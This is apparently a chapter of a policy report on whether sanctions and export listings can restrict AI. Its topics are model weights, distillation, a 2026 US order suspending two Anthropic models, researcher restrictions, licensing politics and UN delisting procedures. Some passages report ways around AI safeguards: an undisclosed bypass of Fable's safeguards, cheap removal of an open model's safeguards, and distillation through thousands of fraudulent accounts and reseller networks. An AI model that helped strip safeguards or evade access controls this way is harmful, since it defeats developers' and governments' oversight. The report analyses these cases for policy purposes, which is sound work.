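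Six months before the rule, Tan reported a broader objection, that strict checks could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. This argument seems weak for now because Chinese manufacturers have few AI chips to export, but it will get stronger as they make more. Tan also pointed out that Washington can cut off rented compute only once. Cutting it off early gives China more time to build a substitute, and American agencies may lose a chance to see what Chinese developers are doing on American clouds.

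Host countries lose rent and have to accept American rules for buildings on their own soil. The five countries that need licences also resent that the requirement exempts an American cloud company in Johor but not its Malaysian competitor. They still have good reason to cooperate because they depend on American chips, and in November 2026 Malaysia was planning to alert its data centres to firms that the United States had blacklisted. But those alerts won't help data centres recognise the unlisted Chinese customers that the new rule also covers.

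## Model weights, model outputs and researchers' knowledge

A data centre operator in Johor can cut off a Chinese customer's access to chips, but it can't take back a model that the customer has already trained on them. A freeze suits money because the same money can't sit in two accounts, so if banks block nine-tenths of a target's money, the target has a tenth left to spend. Model weights can be copied, and a target with one copy left after investigators delete nine can still do everything it could do with ten. Rented compute is more like money, since the owner can refuse to rent the target any more hours and sell them to someone else.

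Hosting websites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls sharing weights irreversible. The developer can't make people who have downloaded a model install a safety fix.

### Closed, stolen and published weights

What a listing can do depends on who already has the weights.

| Where the weights are | What a listing can do | What it can't do |
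|---|---|---|
| Only on the developer's computers | Keep the target from getting the weights or using the model | Take back answers the target has saved |
| Stolen by the target | Deny the target chips, cloud services and some customers | Recover the copies |
| Published for anyone to download | Deny the target chips to run them on | Stop the target from downloading them |

Leaked weights spread quickly. In late February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating. A listing could make it harder for a thief to run a stolen model, but officials would first have to identify the thief. That may be hard, because a company that runs stolen weights on its own computers shows outsiders only the model's answers.

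The best-known American prosecution for AI theft concerned files describing Google's chips and data centres, not model weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for sharing trade secrets with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A listing has the least effect on published weights. Zhipu's entry on the Entity List restricts what others may send to the company, but Zhipu can still release its models to anyone. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits, programs that attack a flaw in software, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this report and adds that a few thousand dollars of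 compute is enough to remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. The committee is campaigning against American companies' use of Chinese models, but it didn't run the tests itself, and the US standards agency also rated the model the most capable open model for cyberattacks.

Anyone who downloads such a model can rename it and build it into another product. The committee compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A renamed model may be harder to find than that equipment was. Even the Treasury's stricter sanctions might not cover a free download, because the law behind them exempts "informational materials" such as books and films.

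Published weights also help listed companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are available worldwide. American export rules generally don't apply to published software, so a listed developer can lawfully download an American model and, if it has the chips, train it further.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The US government first tried to control weights directly in January 2025. Besides limiting chip sales, the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. It made exceptions for companies based in close allies. The rule didn't apply to published weights, or to any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have reduced what it covered.

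Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days earlier, so the licence requirement for weights never took practical effect. When officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no rule written for the purpose.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government improvised by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters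 about specific buyers in China.

Lutnick's letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to the two models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Foreigners with US permanent residence were exempt. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

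Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending a product, and the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

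According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, because the order applied equally to users in Canada.

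It is also unclear whether using a model is an export, because the user never receives the weights and BIS had long treated both remote use of software and rented compute as outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes treating a customer's access as a release of technology as a stretch, but says that employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive technology. The government's legal case was therefore stronger against a small group of Anthropic's staff than against hundreds of millions of customers. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

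On 26 June Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 only, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security problems. Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July.

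The order named a supplier and two products instead of a target, so it wasn't a listing. It was also much easier to issue than an Entity List entry, because the agencies didn't have to vote. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) called it the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. The order worked within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights. If Anthropic had published them a week earlier, the same order would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running.

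### Distillation as access without weights

The order also left users with the answers they had already saved, and a developer can train another model on those, a method called distillation. Distillation doesn't copy everything a model can do, and it still takes compute, but even a small set of answers can be useful. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports the case, which comes from a review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

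Commercial developers have worked on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic already refused customers in China and most Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

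Unlike a developer that splits its chips between providers, a distiller loses almost nothing by splitting its queries across thousands of accounts, because it can easily combine the answers in one file.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but didn't claim that the government had ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

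The agencies accused Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026, about eighteen months after BIS listed the company. If they are right, the listing did little to stop Zhipu from using American models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

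People who follow the Chinese developers disagree about how much of their progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne). *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps a model learn to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Anthropic thinks the developers depend on distillation to a significant degree, but it competes with them and supports export controls.

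A rough calculation shows why both sides can point to the same campaigns. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. Developers train large models on well over ten trillion tokens, so the answers would make up less than a third of 1% of one model's training text. But developers can use such answers to teach a model the skills they most want, such as reasoning and coding, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference.

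The delay to Zhipu's next model is better evidence than the totals. American developers' success in blocking distillation caused part of that delay, so losing access does set developers back. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a permanent cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now also use open models as teachers. A complete cut-off would probably delay some Chinese developers by months but seems unlikely to stop any of the large ones.

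A listing can't do much about an account opened under a false name, though it can punish the developer afterwards by restricting its access to chips. Listing the resellers might do more. Like chip brokers, they are probably fewer and harder to replace than the accounts they run.

### Restrictions on individual researchers

Governments can restrict where researchers work and travel and which computers they use, but they can't freeze what researchers know. The Security Council has tried to restrict nuclear scientists. In March 2007 it listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's military nuclear research. He continued to direct military research in Iran until assassins killed him in November 2020. He worked for the Iranian government, so an asset freeze and a ban on foreign travel did not threaten his job. A Chinese AI researcher whose employer and government want the work to continue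 would be in much the same position.

The Council has also tried to restrict what people can learn. In December 2006 it told states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's nuclear programme. The Netherlands responded in 2008 by closing some degree courses and nuclear sites to Iranians, regardless of their views or plans. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unjustified discrimination.

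The United States has put some of its tightest limits on its own people. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The rule worked quickly because people had to choose between keeping their jobs and obeying the law, but Chinese engineers kept what their American colleagues had already taught them.

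People can also change their nationality, though few will. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. In May 2025 BIS warned that Americans might also need a licence to help train an AI model if they know it is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in certain countries. The warning doesn't cover most commercial work on AI.

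China restricts its researchers for the opposite reason, to keep their knowledge at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. An American travel ban would add little to the restrictions on these people.

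American officials could name individuals. Anthropic traced some of the distillation accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A Treasury listing would cut these people off from American employers, conferences and cloud services, but DeepSeek could give the task to someone else. A listing would also punish employees for what was presumably company policy.

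Restrictions on whole groups do more harm to people who have done nothing wrong. Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees because of their nationality, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that the ban could affect 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year, mostly because of where they had studied.

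The United States may also lose more from such bans than China does. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, so a ban on entry keeps many people in China who would otherwise work in the United States. A bad precedent is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950. The government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme.

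### How past access ages

Knowledge of AI probably goes out of date much faster than knowledge of rockets did in the 1950s. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, presumably because the old model's answers were not enough. A listing that actually denied a developer every new model would therefore hurt it, even though the developer would keep the answers it had already collected.

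The advantage from each new model is fairly short-lived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Zhipu's open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after five months. A government that keeps a new closed model from a competitor can expect to delay the competitor by about that long, and then has to withhold the next model too.

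China can also withhold future models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did so, American companies that rely on Chinese open weights would keep the versions they have but get no newer ones.

A copy of a model's weights becomes less useful to a competitor as newer models appear, but it can do as much harm as before. A model that can write an attack on a hospital's software today will still be able to write it in 2030, and the attack will work wherever nobody has fixed the flaw. A government that wants to keep a rival behind can list that rival at almost any time and deny it the next model. But to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, the government has to act before anyone publishes or steals the weights, when it can't yet know whom to list.

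## Licences, exemptions and lobbying of the listing government

A target that can't get round a listing can ask the authority that imposed it for relief. The UN lets listed people pay their rent or fly to peace talks, and the US Commerce Department can license sales to a company on its Entity List. UN exemptions are mostly small and follow written rules, whereas American decisions on AI chips have involved billions of dollars, and President Trump has made several himself.

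### UN exemptions

UN asset freezes allow money to be released for ordinary living costs. Under the Yemen sanctions, according to the UN Security Council, a government that holds a target's money must notify the sanctions committee before releasing any for basic expenses, such as food, rent, medicine and legal fees, and may go ahead unless the committee decides against it. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval, which any one member can block. The North Korea rules also include an exemption for the country's diplomatic missions.

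Listed people have more say over travel exemptions. According to the United Nations, people listed under the Sudan sanctions can request one by writing to the committee's chair themselves or through their own government. The travel rules in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed trips for humanitarian need, including religious obligations.

Committees also let listed people travel to negotiate. The Express Tribune reported that Vietnam asked for a single exemption to cover every listed North Korean official attending the February 2019 summit with President Trump in Hanoi, and that no Council member objected. The committee had granted the same kind of exemption for the Singapore summit in June 2018. An exemption can only make a meeting possible, and the Hanoi talks failed.

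From 2019, an exemption from the UN travel ban let a group of listed Taliban leaders attend peace talks, and in February 2020 the Taliban signed an agreement with the United States in Doha. They also used the exemption for other purposes, and the Afghan government protested in December 2020 after videos showed members of the negotiating team visiting wounded fighters in Pakistan. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the exemption let their ministers conduct ordinary diplomacy. It ended in August 2022 because Security Council members couldn't agree on renewing it. When renewal requires consensus, an expiry date is a useful safeguard because any member can end the exemption by refusing to extend it.

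Financial exemptions have also caused problems. Between 2012 and 2017, Belgium let about €2 billion in interest and dividends leave the frozen accounts of Libya's state investment fund because it believed the freeze covered only the original assets. UN investigators disagreed. Belgium's interpretation of an unclear rule was enough to release the money, so the fund's allies did not need to lobby anyone.

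Consensus can also delay harmless requests. Aid projects for North Korea, some of them Unicef's, had been waiting since the first half of 2025 when The Sun Malaysia reported on them in February 2026. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that aid groups have often criticised committees for deciding on exemptions in private, and that nobody can appeal a final decision. The Council had already removed much of this problem for asset freezes in December 2022. Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption* explains that payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid no longer break a freeze, so aid groups don't have to ask first.

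### How an export licence works

The exporter applies for an American export licence, so Nvidia, for example, would argue for a sale to a Chinese customer, which may never deal with an American official. The Commerce Department consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, as it does on listings, but if they disagree about a licence, a Commerce official decides, subject to appeal. Each Entity List entry includes the policy officials will follow when reviewing applications, and for many entries that policy is a presumption of refusal.

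Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved 69% of applications to supply Huawei, granting 113 licences worth $61 billion. They approved over 90% of applications to supply the chip manufacturer SMIC, granting 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion. A licence only permits a sale, so actual trade may have been much smaller. Even so, the two companies faced very different restrictions despite being on the same list.

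The public knows these figures only because a committee of the House of Representatives released them. US law treats licence applications as confidential, partly to protect exporters' trade secrets. This makes it hard to judge what effect any listing has had. If a listed developer keeps buying chips, outsiders often can't tell whether it has found a smuggler or its supplier has a licence.

### ZTE

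ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company that nearly closed under a 2018 denial order, had the most powerful advocate in China's leader, Xi Jinping, who asked Trump to look into the case. On 13 May 2018 Trump wrote that the order had cost too many jobs in China and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. ZTE accepted a settlement, and BIS lifted the order in July.

Officials gave different reasons for lifting the ban on ZTE. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, stressed how strict the settlement was. Trump pointed out that ZTE bought many parts from American companies, and tied the case to wider trade talks. Peter Navarro, his trade adviser, called it a personal favour to Xi that would build goodwill for the Singapore summit. Senators from both parties objected that Trump was trading away a law-enforcement case. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored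 the ban, but Congress dropped that provision.

ZTE had also hired a lobbying firm that employed a former Trump campaign aide. The hiring is weak evidence that lobbying influenced Trump, because Xi's request and the trade talks are enough to explain what he did.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's club in Florida, and on 9 April NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20. That same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip, which Nvidia announced within a week. The dinner was therefore not proof that Nvidia had influenced the government's decision.

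Huang kept arguing that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market. He met Trump in July, and Nvidia then announced that the government had promised it licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated a lower share.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that selling China the H20, a weaker chip, would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and he linked the licences to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Former security officials replied that the H20 was very good at running finished models and would help China's military. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution bans taxes on exports and that the export-control statute bans fees for licence applications.

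In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the proceeds. By BIS's measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Trump said the decision would protect national security and support American jobs, while critics in Congress said it gave away much of the American lead in computing power. A January 2026 rule set conditions, including testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing, which avoids the ban on export taxes.

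The revenue share is the weakest part of both deals because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't affect who uses an H20 or for what purpose, whereas ZTE's settlement changed who ran the company and who monitored it. Nvidia also earned little from the licences at first, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. It reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

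### G42 in the United Arab Emirates

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. It has never been on the Entity List, but in January 2024 the chairman of a House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider adding it because of its ties to Chinese companies. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security terms worked out with the US government.

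The Emirati government also asked for chips directly. In March 2025 it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and in May the two governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The department said the sales would extend American leadership in AI and that G42 had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

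Critics worried that Chinese companies might use the chips, and pointed to the Trump family's business interests. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that another Emirati firm chaired by Tahnoon had used $2 billion of a cryptocurrency from a Trump family company, in a deal announced two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The overlap is a good reason for an outside review of the licences, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong, since G42 had made real concessions on China more than a year earlier.

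### What connections are worth to a company

Single cases can't show whether connected companies usually do better. Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas tested this for American tariffs, using about 7,000 requests by publicly traded companies for exemptions from Trump's first tariffs on China. Companies won exemptions more often if they had given more money to Republicans, and less often if they had given more to Democrats. Officials decided these requests case by case on technical grounds, much as they do with export licences. The same test would be hard to run on chip licences because the applications are secret.

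Better data exist on the help targets get from their own governments. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) studied American and European sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. These were national sanctions, not UN ones. Ahn worked as an economist at the US State Department, which helped choose the targets.

They identified 584 sanctioned companies, including firms connected to sanctioned individuals. They found 545 of these in a commercial database, added 2,392 subsidiaries, and compared them with about 78,000 other companies in the same countries and lines of business from 2012 to 2016. They compared changes over time, so a fall in the oil price that hurt every Russian oil company equally would cancel out. On average, sanctioned companies lost about a quarter of their revenue, half their assets and a third of their staff relative to their peers.

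Ahn and Ludema then asked whether the Russian state had protected the companies it needed most. They combined three official Russian lists into one of 374 "strategic" companies, 40 of which were under sanctions. Their estimates imply these changes relative to unsanctioned peers:

| Measure | Other sanctioned companies | Strategic sanctioned companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27% lower | 1% lower |
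| Assets | 51% lower | 32% lower |
| Employees | 35% lower | 20% lower |

Russia helped sanctioned companies with contracts, loans and capital. A month after sanctions began, it gave Bank Rossiya the sole contract to handle payments in its $36 billion wholesale electricity market. State ownership made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for whether a company was strategic, so a company's usefulness to the government apparently mattered more than who owned it.

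The protection result is based on only 40 companies, and the difference for employees could easily be due to chance. Strategic companies may also have needed fewer Western goods in the first place. The figures compare companies with their peers, so they overstate a company's own loss if its customers moved to those peers.

Companies that the United States or the EU had blocked by name showed no significant loss of revenue, assets or staff, which looks odd for anyone who wants to use lists. The losses came from limits on whole sectors and from ties to sanctioned individuals. Ahn and Ludema suspect that foreign firms had begun to avoid all Russian arms makers and banks, which would also hurt the unsanctioned peers and hide the effect of blocking.

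Protection also costs the government that provides it. The 2017 draft estimates that replacing lost revenue cost Russia $13 billion or more, while Ahn's 2022 slides, *The Sword and the Shield*, put the cost of shielding at $77 billion. These estimates are so far apart that they show only that the cost was large. Ahn argues that this cost should count as a success for sanctions aimed at a government. That makes sense if the aim is to put pressure on Moscow, but much less sense for AI chips, where the aim is to slow the company down and a subsidy may pay for the domestic factories that replace American suppliers.

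Other research is less favourable to sanctions. University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) describes a study in which targeted Russian firms suffered only modest, temporary losses and adapted by reorganising subsidiaries, changing suppliers or seeking state support. The two studies differ on the size of the damage, but in both, state support softened it. *The sword and the shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2019) also reports larger losses in industries that relied on Western services. An AI developer that relies on Nvidia would probably be especially vulnerable.

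### The unpublished framework for testing models

By the summer of 2026 the US government was also influencing who could use new American models. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July OpenAI got what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

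*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that the government had begun choosing which companies got early access. A White House official denied that it approves releases. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said it had finished its AI framework by 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them.

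Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the text of the US government's framework for AI model release, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it withheld the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release. The government cited national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those grounds.

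Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Knowing which companies are testing a powerful model would be useful to a hacker, and the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. It is harder to see why the government can't publish any part of a seven-page framework or say what law it relies on.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. The think tank opposes much of what Trump does, and it doesn't claim that this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out while the names are secret. Just Security adds that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. A voluntary system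 is much harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest in court.

The trusted partners are in effect on a list that grants access. The UN's lists and the Entity List are public, so a company can find out that it is on one, but a company missing from the partner list may not know that anyone considered it.

### Limits on discretion

Case-by-case decisions let officials correct a mistake for one company without rewriting a rule, and offer relief in return for better conduct, which a fixed ban doesn't allow. But officials can also trade relief for something unrelated, as when the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule under a trade deal. A target that sees this has less reason to change its conduct and more reason to wait for a deal or find someone who knows the President.

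| Safeguard | Example | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published licence data | Britain's quarterly statistics, by destination | Quietly exempting most of a target's trade | Can expose exporters' customers |
| Fixed criteria | The UN's 2022 humanitarian exemption | Favouring one applicant over another | Companies design to the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 |
| Reports to legislators | A 2025 US law requiring yearly reports on licences for listed parties in China and some other countries | Hiding approvals from Congress | Legislators may release only what suits them |
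| Approval by several parties | UN sanctions committees | One government selling relief for its own benefit | One member can cause long delays |

Requiring several parties to approve a licence or exemption protects much less inside one government than at the UN. The American president has no authority over France, but he can dismiss the heads of the four departments that review export licences. Requiring more departments to approve the H20 deal would probably not have stopped it.

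Publishing licences looks more useful. The Commerce Department could publish every large chip licence six months after granting it, with the type and number of chips, the buyer and any payment. The delay would protect most commercial secrets, since chip prices and orders change quickly. Researchers could then check whether politically connected companies get more licences, and exporters that were refused could see whether a competitor got approval for the same sale.

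## Errors, appeals and removal from a list

A licence or exemption lets a target do one particular thing while its name stays on the list. Delisting removes the name, which matters most to people who should never have been listed. For years the UN gave these people almost no chance to prove that their listing was wrong, and a Saudi businessman's lawsuits in Europe helped to change that.

### The Kadi case

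The UN listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi on 17 October 2001 as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his assets two days later. Nobody told him the reasons or showed him the evidence, according to a court press release, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013). He sued in December 2001.

A lower EU court dismissed the case in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had to carry out the Security Council's decision, so EU judges could review the EU measure that did so only against the few rules of international law that bind even the UN.

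The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed in September 2008. It held that EU judges must check every EU measure against fundamental rights, including one that copies a UN listing. The UN listing still stood, but the court annulled the EU's freeze on Kadi's assets because he had had no chance to answer the case against him. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct this.

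The 2008 judgment didn't require officials to warn people before listing them for the first time, since a warning would let them move their money. Officials had to give reasons when they listed someone or as soon as possible afterwards. A government can therefore list someone without warning and still give them a fair hearing.

In October 2008 the UN committee released a summary of its reasons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave Kadi 19 days to respond and then kept him on the EU list. It had seen no evidence beyond the summary. Kadi sued again and won in 2010. The EU appealed, and in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) the judges went through the allegations one by one:

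| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| He helped to run a foundation that joined Al-Qaida in 2001 | It was a charity and had closed by 1998 | No evidence of the link |
| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to bin Laden | He hired him for refugee work and knew of no such ties | Perhaps enough in 2002, but too old by 2008 |
| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man | No way to check the statement |
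| Plotters may have met at a Bosnian bank he part-owned | It was a commercial investment, and audits found no terrorist funding | No evidence of the meetings |
| His Albanian firms passed money to extremists | He denied it | Too vague, with no firms, dates or recipients named |

Under the 2013 judgment, officials have to show that their reasons are sound, and the target doesn't have to prove innocence. One well-supported reason is enough to keep a name on the list. Judges can ask to see secret evidence and may let the target see only a summary of it. If officials won't show the evidence to the judges, the judges decide without it.

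The UN had already lifted its measures against Kadi in 2012, as FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) notes. Also in 2012, a federal court in Washington upheld his separate American listing on many of the same allegations, including the one about the bank, and the US Treasury didn't remove him until November 2014. American judges mostly ask whether the agency had a reasonable basis in its own files, which may be classified. The European and American courts probably disagreed less about Kadi than about how much proof a government must provide.

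### How the case changed the UN

*How UN Counter-Terrorism Sanctions Are Made* (Moiseienko, 2023) describes the UN's reforms as a response to the Kadi litigation. The UN Charter obliged EU governments to freeze Kadi's money, but their own court had annulled the freeze. The judgments also made the whole list less credible, and the Council depends on governments believing in the list enough to enforce it.

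The timing supports only part of this account. The Council opened an office for removal requests in 2007 and began publishing its reasons for listings in 2008, both before the first judgment in Kadi's favour. Researchers at Brown University had also been pressing for fairer procedures. The biggest reform, an independent Ombudsperson, came in December 2009, fifteen months after that judgment. In 2013, the EU court found that the UN's procedures still didn't give listed people effective judicial protection.

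### Two ways off a UN list

The focal point is the UN office that receives removal requests for every UN list except the one for Islamic State (ISIL) and Al-Qaida. As Niederberger and Biersteker describe the process, the focal point first sends a request to the government that proposed the name and to the target's home government. If neither responds within three months, the focal point informs the whole sanctions committee. If no member recommends removal within another month, the request fails, even if nobody has argued against it. If a government does take up the request, every committee member still has to agree. In July 2024 the Council gave the focal point a larger role in gathering information but still required consensus.

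A person on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list can appeal to the Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, can meet the person and then recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has stood unless every committee member votes to reject it, though a member can refer the case to the full Council. Under the focal point process, by contrast, one member's objection can keep a name on the list.

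By December 2021 the Ombudsperson had finished 88 cases, recommending removal in 65 and refusing it in 23. The Council had never voted down a recommendation. The total later reached 102 fully processed cases, of which 71 succeeded and 31 failed (United Nations, 2024). The success rate was 74% in the first 88 cases but only 43% in the next 14, perhaps because the weakest listings were removed first. At least one more person has been removed since, in June 2025 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

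A success rate of about 70% suggests that the committee had left many names on the list that it could not justify to an independent reviewer. The rate can't be applied to the whole list, because people with good cases are more likely to apply. Some successful applicants may also have belonged on the list when the UN added them, since the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now.

### Who gets off, and after how long

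Niederberger and Biersteker count 516 removals among 1,486 UN targets up to December 2021. The removed targets had been listed for an average of eleven years. Both totals leave out 37 Iranian names that the UN had also removed.

| UN list | Names ever listed | Removed | Share removed | Average time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 294 | 200 | 68% | 181 months |
| ISIL and Al-Qaida | 601 | 251 | 42% | 104 months |
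| Taliban | 186 | 46 | 25% | 100 months |
| Iran | 121 | 37 | 31% | Not available |
| The ten others together | 321 | 19 | 6% | About 26 months |

The Iraq list and the ISIL and Al-Qaida list account for 87% of the 516 removals, for different reasons. The Council was winding down its sanctions on Saddam Hussein's former government, which is also why the average time before removal is so long. Without Iraq, it would be a little over eight years. On the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, the Council was removing weak entries after the complaints about fairness. It also removed some Taliban names to encourage peace talks. People on the ten smaller lists, which mostly concern civil wars, had little chance of removal. The averages cover only people who were removed, so they understate how long a typical listing lasts.

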